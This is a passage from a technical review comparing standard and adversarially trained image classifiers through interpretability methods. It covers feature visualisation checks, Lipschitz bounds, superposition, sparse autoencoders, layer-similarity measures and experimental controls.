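The control compares the unfamiliar photographs with one another, but the original check compares synthetic images with ordinary photographs. A closer control would pair ImageNet-V2 photographs with ImageNet photographs of the same category. Even if unfamiliarity explained why the network processes synthetic images differently, they would be no better a guide to how it processes photographs.

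The evidence also covers only ten output units of one standard network, and none of the hidden units that researchers usually want to explain. Geirhos and colleagues say that other networks might give different results. They didn't run the check on a robust network, so it is unknown whether the clearer synthetic images of robust networks would score higher.

Passing the check wouldn't prove that an image explains the unit well either. If a unit detects grass and its synthetic image shows a realistic cow on grass, the network will process the image much like a photograph of a cow, and the viewer will still wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. The photographs that activate a unit most strongly pass the check almost by definition.

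### Why knowing the peak isn't enough

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether a better version of feature visualisation could be guaranteed to work. They treated a unit as a function that turns an image into a number. At its best, feature visualisation supplies the images with the lowest and highest activations, and those two activations. They asked whether anyone could use this information to predict a new image's activation exactly, to within a small error, or at least well enough to tell whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

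Suppose an "image" has a single pixel, whose value runs from 0 to 1. A unit has its minimum activation, 0, at a pixel value of 0.2, and its maximum, 1, at 0.8. Many different units fit this description. One stays at 0 up to a pixel value of 0.5, then climbs steadily to 1 at 0.8. Another climbs from 0 at 0.2 to 1 at 0.5 and stays there. At a pixel value of 0.5, the first unit's activation is 0 and the second's is 1.

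Any prediction for that pixel value will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the two units. Always guessing 0.5 keeps the error to at most 0.5 without any information about where the peak is. Geirhos and colleagues proved that this holds for neural networks in general, and even for functions that only rise or only fall. Their argument also applies to a handful of top-activating photographs, because a few high points don't determine the rest of a function.

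The situation improves if we know how fast the activation can change. A function has a Lipschitz constant of at most L if

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le L\,|x - y|$$

for all inputs x and y. In the example, this bound limits the activation from both sides:

$$\max\big(0,\;1 - L|x-0.8|\big)\;\le\; f(x)\;\le\;\min\big(1,\;L|x-0.2|\big)$$

The activation has to rise by 1 over a distance of 0.6, so L can't be lower than 1/0.6, or 1.67. If it is exactly 1.67, the unit has no room to deviate, and its activation must follow a straight line between the two points. A higher bound allows more possibilities:

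| Known bound L | Possible activations at 0.5 | Pixel values where the activation is certainly high or certainly low |
|---|---|---|
| 1.67 | 0.5 | All except 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | Below 0.45 and above 0.55 |
| 3.33 | 0 to 1 | 0.05 to 0.35 and 0.65 to 0.95 |
| 10 | 0 to 1 | 0.15 to 0.25 and 0.75 to 0.85 |

If the bound is 3.33 or more, a pixel value of 0.5 can give any activation, and no prediction method can guarantee telling high activations from low ones for every input. However, the theorem concerns the worst input. Even with a bound of 10, anyone who knows the bound can be sure that pixel values within 0.05 of the peak give a high activation. The synthetic image is then informative about images close to it, but photographs are rarely that close.

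Even a unit that simply adds up weighted pixels can be ambiguous. Take an image with two pixels, p and q, and these two units:

$$f = 0.9p - 0.1q + 0.1 \qquad g = 0.1p - 0.9q + 0.9$$

Both f and g reach their maximum, 1, when p is 1 and q is 0, and their minimum, 0, when p is 0 and q is 1. But when both pixels are 1, f gives 0.9 and g gives 0.1. This is the reverse of the earlier example, where two units treat photographs alike but have very different synthetic images.

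The ambiguity comes from letting each pixel go to its limit. If the ascent instead fixed the picture's norm, as Erhan and colleagues did in 2009, the best picture would be proportional to the weights and would distinguish f from g. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation can help in this way. So a constraint that researchers add to make a picture readable may sometimes also make it more informative, though this argument covers only linear units.

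### Does adversarial training provide a bound?

Robust networks are less sensitive to small changes, and the theory works best for functions that change slowly, but this does not guarantee that their synthetic images show how a unit treats real ones. The theory requires a small, known bound on how fast the function changes, and that bound must hold everywhere. Adversarial training only lowers the loss under perturbations near the training images.

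Suppose the training images in the one-pixel example are at 0.3 and 0.7, and the perturbation budget is 0.05. Training might make the unit's activation nearly constant from 0.25 to 0.35 and from 0.65 to 0.75, but still let it change sharply anywhere between 0.35 and 0.65. The training also doesn't target hidden units directly, so a unit's activation can change a lot under attack as long as the rest of the network keeps the loss low.

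The bound would also have to be very strict. If the images that excite a unit least and most differ by 0.6 in the L-infinity norm, a bound of 3.33 would mean that no perturbation of 4/255 could change the unit's activation by more than about 5% of its range. The adversarial training objective does not require this.

*Does Order Matter* (2026) describes adversarial training and controlling Lipschitz constants as separate lines of work. Finding a network's exact constant is computationally intractable in general, so researchers usually multiply the constants of the individual layers to get an upper bound, as *LiST* (2026) explains. If each of 50 layers had a constant of 1.2, this bound would be about 9,100, even if the network's output changed much more slowly in practice.

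Such global bounds are usually too loose to be informative, according to *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025), so researchers often calculate a local bound around one input instead. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) does this for a standard and a robustly trained network for handwritten digits, and compares the results with a simple global bound of 236.4. By the paper's formula, if the predicted digit scored 10 points higher than the runner-up, that global bound would guarantee that the prediction stays the same only for changes of size 0.03 or less. A tighter local bound helps certify the answer for one picture, but it doesn't limit how much the network's responses can differ between a photograph and a synthetic image far from it.

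Even training that aims to limit a network's Lipschitz constant may not guarantee a limit. The method in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) penalises a network if its output changes too much between a training example and a nearby sampled point, but the paper acknowledges that this doesn't ensure any particular constant.

Designers can also enforce a bound. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025), a small network with an enforced bound classified CIFAR-10 images about as accurately as an unconstrained one, and fooling it took larger perturbations. Such networks would be better for testing the theory than adversarially trained ones, although knowing the bound would not help if it were several hundred.

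### What happened with a robust ResNet-50

Geirhos and colleagues examined a robust ResNet-50 from Salman and colleagues, trained with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. In a standard ResNet-50, synthetic images usually activated the units much more strongly than photographs did. In the robust network, the two activation ranges were closer together, and for some units a few photographs produced slightly higher activations than the synthetic images.

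An extreme activation shows how a unit behaves in conditions that photographs never create. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) used gradient ascent on a model of the brain to maximise its predicted response in an area that reacts to faces. The predicted response to their images was about four times as strong as the response to a photograph of a face. Bladon and Bent describe such images as adversarial super-stimuli, not as typical examples of what the area responds to.

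The size of the gap depends on the recipe, though. When Görgün and colleagues tested 90 inner units of a standard ResNet-50, synthetic images from the 2017 recipe activated a unit more strongly than its 50 top photographs in only 31% of pairs, and those from MACO in only 26%, even though both kinds of image were made to maximise the activation. A comparison of standard and robust networks should therefore report the activations reached, since a smaller gap could mean either that the robust units behave more naturally or that the ascent stopped too early.

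People may recognise more in robust networks' synthetic images, but a second observation suggests that these images are still far from natural. Geirhos and colleagues had trained a small separate network to distinguish photographs from GoogLeNet's synthetic images, including unfinished ones from earlier in the ascent. It was right 99.49% of the time on new images. Without retraining, it was right 99.19% of the time on the robust ResNet-50's synthetic images.

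The classifier's 99.19% result doesn't show that the robust network itself treats the two kinds of image differently. The classifier works directly on pixels, so it might rely on a faint texture that the robust network ignores. The layer-by-layer check would address this question and is the obvious next experiment.

Some indirect evidence suggests that robust networks would do better. McNeal and Ratan Murty made small changes to photographs to alter one brain model's predictions, then tested whether the same changes affected other models. Changes designed for models built on standard networks often had little effect on the others. Those designed for models built on robust networks transferred better and altered the pictures in meaningful ways. But these changes were small and started from photographs, whereas feature visualisation usually starts from noise and changes the image much more.

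Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone can alter a network, even a robust one, so that its visualisations mislead people while its behaviour on photographs stays almost the same.

### Why people still do better than chance

People who see synthetic images beat chance in the forced-choice test. Geirhos and colleagues consider this compatible with a peak guaranteeing nothing about other inputs, because a person's way of reading the images can happen to suit the unit being tested. According to the theory, however, for every unit that the person predicts correctly, there is another possible unit with the same synthetic images for which the same reasoning fails. The person cannot know in advance which of the two they are looking at.

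The strength of this reply depends on how often training produces misleading units. The theory covers every possible network, but training on photographs produces only some of them. Above-chance scores are evidence that real units are more predictable than the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues answer that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but they leave open how likely this is in practice.

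The test is also easier than the problem in the theory, because participants choose between two photographs from opposite ends of a unit's range. The theory implies that a prediction needs support beyond the synthetic image, such as knowledge of the training data or tests on photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues still recommend using synthetic images to explore a network and form hypotheses, but not to confirm them. They also advise combining the images with other methods, such as real photographs. *Probing the Probes* cites their result as a reason to question how useful synthetic images are for interpretability. If such images are only for exploring, a clearer picture from a robust network is a good reason to suspect that a unit detects, say, dogs' muzzles, but confirming it would take photographs with and without muzzles.

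### Are more linear units easier to understand?

The theory suggests that simpler functions should be easier to understand from a synthetic image. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 GoogLeNet units, using the human scores from the 2023 experiment. For each unit, they started from its top 20 photographs and ran gradient ascent for 512 steps. At each step they measured the angle between the current gradient and the next. For a perfectly linear unit the gradient never changes direction, so all the angles are zero.

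Units with smaller angles at the start of the ascent tended to have higher human scores, with a rank correlation of −0.36 (p = 0.001). The angle accounts for about 13% of the variation in the rankings. Including later steps weakened the correlation. A second measure, the distance between the path of the ascent and a straight line, had almost no correlation with the scores (0.02, p = 0.86).

Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, and the contrast between the two measures is a good reason for caution. They looked at many path lengths, so one strong result is less surprising than it would be in a single planned test. A unit's layer could also explain the link, if units in earlier layers are both more linear and easier to recognise. Comparing units within the same layer would help rule this out.

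The finding suggests that people might understand units in robust networks more easily from synthetic images, because adversarial training reduces sensitivity around photographs and so may also make the gradients there more stable. People did score higher with synthetic images from the robust ResNet-50, but no one has measured these angles for that network, and clearer pictures or more colour detectors could also explain the higher scores.

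### Newer methods and the same check

Several newer methods try to make synthetic images that the network processes more like photographs. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) responds directly to the sanity check. Its method starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise, and raises the unit's activation while keeping the activations h of an earlier layer close to those of the photograph:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_x\,\big[a(x) - \lambda\,\|h(x) - h(x_0)\|\big]$$

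The method applies the same random crops and noise to both pictures at every step. A very small λ fills the result with hallucinated patterns, while a very large one leaves it barely different from the photograph. Limiting changes in an early layer works better than limiting changes in pixels, which tends to produce faint patterns over the whole image.

The paper repeated the layer-by-layer check with Pearson correlation, and conventional synthetic images again did badly. But with a suitable λ, the accentuated photographs resembled photographs of the target category at least as closely as those photographs resembled one another.

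This shows that gradient ascent doesn't have to produce images that the network processes unnaturally. But the test is much easier for this method to pass, because the method starts from a real photograph and penalises changes in the kind of activations that the test compares. An unaltered photograph of the right category would also pass, though it wouldn't explain anything about the unit.

A synthetic image that looks natural can also mislead. When *Feature Accentuation* alters a photograph of an iguana to raise its "school bus" score, bus-like features appear, even though the original photograph suppressed the "school bus" unit. A viewer might conclude that the network had detected something like a bus in the iguana. The method therefore adds a mask that shows changes only where the original photograph contributed to the activation.

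VITAL, a method by Görgün and colleagues, generates images whose activations match those of real photographs in several layers. The researchers also fed each synthetic image back into the network used to generate it. ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of VITAL's images to the intended category, but only 29% of MACO's and 21% of those from the 2017 recipe. An image can raise the intended category's score and still fail this test if it raises another category's score more. The results also depend on the settings, as MACO's figure fell to 2% when the researchers generated larger images.

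Like *Feature Accentuation*, VITAL optimises images for something close to what the check measures. A high score therefore shows that the optimisation worked, and researchers need a separate test of whether the image explains the unit.

Zhou and colleagues use a different standard, calling a set of images faithful if its average activation reaches a chosen level and interpretable if it stays close to the distribution of natural images. Their method gives more weight to images with high activations, without a sharp cut-off. They proved that, at the same average activation, this weighting stays at least as close to the distribution of natural images as taking all images above a threshold. In a two-dimensional simulation, it also changed less when they slightly raised the target activation.

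Sampling images at a chosen activation level avoids relying on a single peak, the main weakness that Geirhos and colleagues identified. But an image can produce the right activation even if earlier layers process it differently from real images, so matching the activation doesn't guarantee a good score on the layer-by-layer check.

*Feature Accentuation* also includes a more independent test, with human participants. They saw an explanation of why a photograph strongly activated a feature despite being unlike the feature's top images, then chose which of two similar photographs also activated it strongly. Accuracy was 50.3% without an explanation, 55.9% with the top photographs and 58.4% with the accentuated photograph. The paper reports a significant advantage for accentuation (p = 0.021), but each percentage has a standard error of about 5 points, so accentuation's lead over the top photographs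 is uncertain.

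## Is the single unit the right thing to compare across networks?

Each method described so far explains one unit at a time, and comparing two networks means adding up those explanations. This makes sense if each unit responds to one kind of thing and the units of one network have counterparts in the other. Both assumptions often fail, possibly more often for standard networks than for robust ones.

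### Units that respond to unrelated things

Researchers have documented polysemantic units in several vision networks, including a GoogLeNet unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars. *Zoom In* traced how such a unit can arise. One layer of GoogLeNet has a unit that detects cars from their windows, bodies and wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads this information over several units that mainly detect dogs, instead of passing it to a dedicated car unit.

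*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied a possible reason for this. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has units. Each feature has its own direction, meaning its own pattern of activation across the units, and the directions overlap. This works best when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because overlapping features then rarely interfere with each other.

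### Three features in two units

In some of their small networks, two units represented three features in a kind of binary code. Suppose dog heads activate unit 1, wheels activate unit 2, and towers activate both. With activations u₁ and u₂ of either 0 or 1, the next layer can recover all three features:

$$\text{dog} = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_1-u_2),\quad \text{wheel} = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_2-u_1),\quad \text{tower} = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_1+u_2-1)$$

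ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

| In the picture | u₁ | u₂ | Dog | Wheel | Tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog head | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheel | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tower | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog head and wheel | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The code works unless a dog head and a wheel appear together, in which case the next layer detects a tower and misses both objects. If such pictures are rare, the network gains a feature and makes few extra errors.

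When activations can also be negative, three equally important features settle into an equilateral triangle, with 120 degrees between their directions. Elhage and colleagues measure how much of a dimension each feature gets. When all the directions have the same length, their measure comes to

$$D_i = \frac{1}{\sum_j \cos^2\theta_{ij}}$$

where θ_ij is the angle between the directions of features i and j. In the triangle, the cosine is 1 for a feature with itself and −1/2 with each of the other two, so D is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or two thirds.

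### What the usual methods would report

Suppose unit 1's activation varies across a collection of photographs, spread evenly from 5 to 10 for 500 photographs of dog heads and from 4 to 8 for another 500 of towers. The top 200 photographs all show dogs, so someone who looks at the first nine, or even the first hundred, will see no towers. Yet between 5 and 8 there are about 375 towers and only 300 dogs.

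Feature visualisation would probably produce dog heads, since they activate the unit most. Adding a diversity term might reveal the towers, but it might also produce a blend of dog and tower. An automatic label would be "dog", which wouldn't tell readers that half the photographs that activate the unit show something else.

This can distort a comparison of two networks. For example, a robust network might use one unit for dog heads and one for wheels, and not represent towers. The standard network's units could get the same two labels, so a count of detectors would show no difference, although the standard network also represents towers. The robust network's units would also seem easier to understand, because their labels would be more complete.

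### How overlapping features could create adversarial examples

Without superposition, a readout of one feature depends only on that feature, so its weights on the input features are (1, 0, 0, …). Elhage and colleagues describe the weights under superposition as something like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is a small amount of interference, not a perturbation budget.

If there are 300 other features and ε is 0.1, the weights have a total length of

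$$\sqrt{1+300\times 0.1^2}=2$$

and a perturbation of a given L2 size can change the readout twice as much as it could without superposition. A perturbation of length 0.5 can change it by 1, enough to make an absent feature look fully present, while changing the feature itself by 0.25 and each of the others by only 0.025. On an ordinary input with three other features present at strength 1, the interference would typically be only about 0.17.

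These weights resemble the dense mixtures in Allen-Zhu and Li's theory of feature purification. But in their theory, the mixture is a by-product of training that contributes almost nothing on ordinary images. Here it results from fitting more features into the layer, so removing the mixture would mean giving up some of those features. This could be one reason why robust networks are less accurate.

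Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on small networks trained to compress and then reconstruct artificial data. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to perturbations a tenth the size of the average input. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminated it only when the training perturbations were 80% as large as the input. They hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because there are good explanations that don't involve it.

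*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) extended these experiments with networks that represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. Making the features sparser increased both superposition and vulnerability, but it also changed the inputs, which complicates the comparison. The adversarially trained networks provide a check because they saw data of the same sparsity as the standard networks, and they had less superposition and were less vulnerable. In the pair of networks examined most closely, the average interference between features was about twice as large in the standard network.

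The amount of superposition didn't fully explain the networks' vulnerability, though. Vulnerability dropped when features formed opposite pairs, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than you'd expect from their amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others.

### Tests in image classifiers

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied the directions that a network uses to calculate its category scores. These are easier to study than hidden features because they are simply the rows of the last weight matrix. In a linear network with encoding weights W_e, the most efficient L2 perturbation for raising category k's score relative to category j's is

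$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j)$$

where w_k and w_j are the two categories' directions. If other categories' directions overlap with the difference between these two, the best attack also changes the evidence for those other categories. PGD found nearly this perturbation in small networks, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were categories, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack.

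They then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the category scores. For each successful attack, they used the overlaps to predict how much the attack would push each category other than the original and the target. When the narrow layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 categories, the predicted and actual pushes had an average correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the average was 0.16.

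The high correlation is good evidence that attacks exploit overlap when a layer is very cramped. The low correlation matters just as much for ordinary networks, because attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, where overlap between categories explained little about the attacks. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. They leave the effect of adversarial training on the arrangement of features to future work.

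### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

Nobody has a list of the true features in a real network, so researchers estimate them with sparse autoencoders. Such an autoencoder converts a layer's activations a into a larger set of features z and rebuilds the activations from them:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}a+b),\qquad \hat a=\sum_i z_i d_i$$

Each d_i is a learned direction. Training minimises

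$$\|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

where the second term keeps most features at zero. Some versions instead keep a fixed number of the strongest features and set the rest to zero.

Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on standard and robust ResNet-18 networks from Salman and colleagues, with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of active features (8, 16 or 32), the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition, since a layer with fewer overlapping features should be easier to reconstruct, and they could think of no other explanation.

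An autoencoder may reconstruct robust layers better simply because their activations vary less. If a robust layer's activations varied along 10 directions and a standard layer's along 100, an autoencoder limited to eight active features would reconstruct the robust layer better even with no overlapping features in either network. Lower variation can even accompany more interference. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, the number of directions needed to capture 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, while the correlation between predicted and actual attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

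The main evidence against a general reduction comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They calculate each autoencoder feature's share p_i of the total activation and convert the shares into an effective number of features:

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

Four equally active features give F = 4, but if one accounts for 70% of the activation and the others for 10% each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of units gives the amount of superposition, and a value above 1 means features must share dimensions.

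In small networks trained on pictures of digits or clothing, adversarial training as much as doubled F when there were only two categories, but cut it by up to 60% when there were ten. In networks with a single hidden layer, it reduced F when the layer had eight units and increased it when the layer had 512. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity gain features that help them resist attacks, while networks without it lose features.

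In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the late ones. The rise in the late layers disappeared when the network was a quarter of its normal width.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with Gorton and Lewis. ImageNet has 100 times as many categories as CIFAR-10, so a ResNet-18 has much less spare capacity there, and F may well fall. F and reconstruction error also measure different things. F can rise because a network uses its existing features more evenly, without adding any. Bereska and colleagues recommend using F only to compare networks under identical settings, not as a literal count.

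### What this would mean for the comparison

If robust networks have less superposition, their units are probably less polysemantic, so a single label or synthetic image would describe more of what each unit does. If a study then found clearer units in the robust network, the result would partly reflect how well single-unit methods suit that network. The two networks would still differ in how they arrange features across units, but the features themselves could be the same.

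Some earlier results fit this. Chen and colleagues found slightly fewer concepts per unit in robust networks, and the robust ResNet-50 had a higher Machine Interpretability Score when the test photographs were less extreme. But if robust units were much less polysemantic, people should also have done clearly better with photographs, and they did not.

Superposition and polysemantic units also don't always go together. If dog heads activate two units equally, and wheels activate one and inhibit the other, the two directions are at right angles and don't interfere, yet both units respond to both dog heads and wheels. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is another example. Earlier researchers had found that it makes units more polysemantic, because the network copies each feature across several of them, but Bereska and colleagues found that it reduced F by up to half.

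Engstrom and colleagues made their clear synthetic images from units in the last layer before the category scores. If the late layers of their robust networks gained features, as ResNet-18's did, reduced superposition can't explain why those images were clear, but nobody has measured F in those networks.

### Finding a unit's counterpart

Unit 57 in one network need not correspond to unit 57 in another. Swapping units 57 and 112 in a layer, along with their weights, would not change how the network classifies any image. Two separately trained networks may therefore have similar units in a different order.

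Units can be matched by running the same photographs through both networks and pairing those whose activations correlate most strongly, but this can fail if the networks divide up their features differently. Suppose a unit in the standard network adds together a response to dogs and a response to towers, while the robust network has a separate unit for each. If the two responses are independent and have equal variance, the standard unit's correlation with either robust unit is only 0.71, even though the two robust units together predict its activation perfectly.

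Correlation can also pair units that detect different things. *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (Jones, 2022) gives the example of a unit for cats' ears in one network and a unit for cats' tails in another. Their activations are highly correlated because most photographs that show one also show the other. Dreyer and colleagues match units by their cropped top images, which should help distinguish ears from tails, but a polysemantic unit's top images may show only one of the things it responds to.

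### Comparing whole layers

Another approach is to compare layers without matching units. The most common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), from *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019):

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B)=\frac{\|B^{\top}A\|_F^2}{\|A^{\top}A\|_F\,\|B^{\top}B\|_F}$$

A and B are the two layers' activation matrices, with one row per image, one column per unit, and each unit's average subtracted. The norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator therefore adds up the squared covariances between every unit in one layer and every unit in the other, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

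Rotating a layer's axes doesn't change its CKA with another layer. This solves the problem of dogs and towers, but it also means CKA can't show whether individual units correspond. The rotated layer in the experiment by Bau and colleagues would have a CKA of exactly 1 with the original, even though it had 80% fewer unique detectors.

CKA also has the problem with ears and tails. Jones reports an average CKA of 0.67 between pairs of nine architectures on ordinary ImageNet photographs. To test whether the networks used the same features, he and his colleagues made inverted images. They changed the pixels of a photograph of one category, such as a toucan, until a network's last layer before the scores responded as it did to a photograph of a cat. If the network recognises cats by their tails, the result should be a toucan with a cat's tail, and a network that relies on ears shouldn't respond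 to it as a cat. Similarity between the architectures was much lower on these images.

*If you've trained one you've trained them all* (2022) found that the similarity between architectures increased with robustness, and concludes that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations. Two other papers found similar trends. *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) used a variant of the similarity measure CKA, and *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) tested which changes to an image two networks both ignore. In the latter, CKA on CIFAR-10 was high for all networks trained in the same way.

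### The result depends on the images

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, repeated the comparison with four measures of similarity and three datasets. Each pair of networks had the same L2 budget. The choice of images mattered more than the choice of measure:

| Networks trained on | Ordinary images | Inverted images |
|---|---|---|
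| ImageNet | Similarity rises with robustness | Similarity rises with robustness |
| 100 ImageNet categories | No consistent rise | Similarity rises with robustness |
| CIFAR-10 | No consistent rise | Similarity rises with robustness |

On ordinary images, however, robust networks agreed with one another about the category less often than standard networks did. Less accurate networks have more ways to disagree, but when Klabunde and colleagues retrained only the final layer of robust ImageNet networks, agreement rose even though accuracy fell. They conclude that much of the disagreement comes from that layer.

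Inverted images are meant to isolate the features a network uses, but they may also make robust networks look more alike because only a robust network's images visibly contain parts of the target. The similar experiment by Engstrom and colleagues shows the same difference. A second network will respond to a visible fin much as the first does, but it may not respond at all to a faint pattern tailored to the first. High similarity on inverted images could therefore show that robust networks don't respond to such patterns, without showing that they process ordinary photographs more alike than standard networks do.

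Most of these results compare robust networks with each other. *If you've trained one you've trained them all* has the most relevant finding for comparing a robust network with a standard one. It reports that the two kinds overlap asymmetrically, which a single similarity score would not show.

### Does selectivity show that a unit matters?

Even with matched units, someone has to decide which ones deserve attention. A natural choice is the most selective units, which respond much more to one category than to others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured selectivity as

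$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{other}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{other}}}$$

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite category and μ_other is its average for the rest. A unit that averages 9 for zebras and 1 for everything else scores 0.8. When they removed units one at a time, selectivity was a poor guide to how much overall accuracy fell.

Overall accuracy can hide severe damage to a single category, however. If removing a unit from an ImageNet network reduces accuracy on zebras from 80% to zero and affects nothing else, overall accuracy falls by only 0.08 percentage points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) confirmed the original finding but also showed that a unit's selectivity does predict the damage to individual categories when it is removed.

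Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, rewarded or penalised selectivity during training. They reduced it by a factor of 2.5 in a network trained on CIFAR-10 without lowering accuracy. So selective units can matter for particular categories in one network even though another can do equally well with far less selective units. A robust network with fewer units for dogs may have lost information about dogs or spread the same information over more units.

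### Do sparse autoencoders solve the problem?

Sparse autoencoders can separate features that share a unit, so the directions they learn might be better to compare than units. In the example above, an autoencoder could learn one direction for dog heads, one for wheels and one for towers. But researchers studying robust vision networks have mainly used autoencoders to measure superposition. Neither Gorton and Lewis nor Bereska and colleagues tested whether people understood the learned features better than the original units. Colin and colleagues did test people on autoencoder features, but not in robust networks.

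Comparing autoencoder features instead of units can still favour robust networks. Gorton and Lewis found that autoencoders reconstruct robust networks more accurately, so the learned features leave out more of what a standard network represents. Researchers could allow more active features for the standard network until the reconstruction errors matched, but its descriptions would then be more complicated.

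The number of features also depends on the settings. In small networks with a known task, Bereska and colleagues found that F levelled off as they enlarged the autoencoder if the penalty on activation was strong enough. With a weak penalty, F kept growing because the autoencoder split single features into several.

Work on language models suggests another weakness of averaging over all features equally. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined hundreds of autoencoders and found that the features responsible for the largest share of activation were less interpretable and more redundant than the others. An equal-weight average can hide this. Whether the same happens in vision networks is an open question, which a comparison could test by weighting features by their share of activation.

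Learned features have no natural order either, so features from two separately trained autoencoders again have to be matched. Bereska and colleagues propose training one autoencoder jointly on a standard and a robust network, so that both networks share one list of features. This could show whether adversarial training replaces vulnerable features with different ones or adds variants of existing features.

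## How can a comparison separate the effect of training from the effect of the tool?

A standard network and a robust one differ in more than adversarial training. The robust network is usually less accurate, its developers may have used different training code, and the settings of the interpretation method may suit one network better than the other. Any of these differences can make the networks' units look different.

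Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that testing a claim about a network requires distinguishing the method's effects from the network's. One of their examples is heatmaps that mark the pixels most relevant to a network's decision. Other researchers had found that some of these heatmaps looked nearly the same after they replaced all the network's weights with random numbers. The heatmaps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no network.

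These are the main ways a comparison of standard and robust units can go wrong, with a control for each:

| Possible cause of a misleading difference | Control |
|---|---|
| Lower accuracy of the robust network | A standard checkpoint with the same accuracy |
| A single norm or perturbation budget | A series of budgets in both norms |
| Chance differences between training runs | Several runs of each kind, with different random seeds |
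| Inactive units | A fixed rule for excluding them, and a count of the exclusions |
| A different mix of layers | The same number of units from each layer, with results for each |
| A threshold that suits one network | A score without a threshold, or results at several thresholds |
| Visualisation settings that suit one network | Results over a range of settings |

### Accuracy and budget

Salman and colleagues trained a suite of networks that makes the first two controls much easier. They used the same procedure for every perturbation budget, training each network from scratch for 90 passes through ImageNet. Their ResNet-50 networks with an L2 budget had these accuracies on unmodified photographs:

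| L2 budget | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.8% | 75.7% | 74.8% | 73.2% | 70.4% | 62.8% | 56.1% |

The network trained with a budget of 0.01 can serve as a control, because an attack that spreads this budget evenly over a picture changes each colour value by less than a hundredth of a step on the 0 to 255 scale. If this network's units differ from the standard network's as much as the units of the network with a budget of 3 do, the perturbations probably aren't the cause.

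The L2 network with a budget of 0.5 is 2.6 percentage points less accurate than the standard one, so a difference that is already clear at this budget is unlikely to come mainly from lower accuracy. The suite also includes an L-infinity network with a budget of 4/255, which is 63.9% accurate, close to the L2 network with a budget of 3. Comparing those two shows the effect of the norm at nearly equal accuracy.

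Networks trained with the same norm and budget may still not be comparable. Chen and colleagues also used an L2 budget of 3, but their robust ResNet-50 was five points less accurate than Salman and colleagues' network. They used seven attack steps of size 0.5, whereas Salman and colleagues used three of size 2, and the batch sizes differed too. Chen and colleagues downloaded their standard networks and trained only the robust ones, so their standard and robust networks may differ in other details of training.

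For larger budgets, the natural control for accuracy is a checkpoint, a copy of the standard network saved partway through training. A checkpoint with 63% accuracy shows what a less accurate network looks like without adversarial training. Standard networks seem to develop colour and texture detectors before object detectors. If the checkpoint has as many colour detectors as the robust network, lower accuracy or incomplete training could explain the difference between the robust network and the fully trained standard one.

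A half-trained network differs from a finished one in more than accuracy, so checkpoints are imperfect controls. Accuracy also tends to jump when the learning rate drops, so there may be few checkpoints near 63%. A useful second control is a standard network trained to completion on fewer photographs, with the number chosen to give that accuracy.

In many of their tests, Chen and colleagues also kept only the photographs that both networks classified correctly, which left 27,343 of 50,000 for ResNet-50. This control prevents simple misclassifications from producing a result, but it selects easier photographs and doesn't make the networks equally good.

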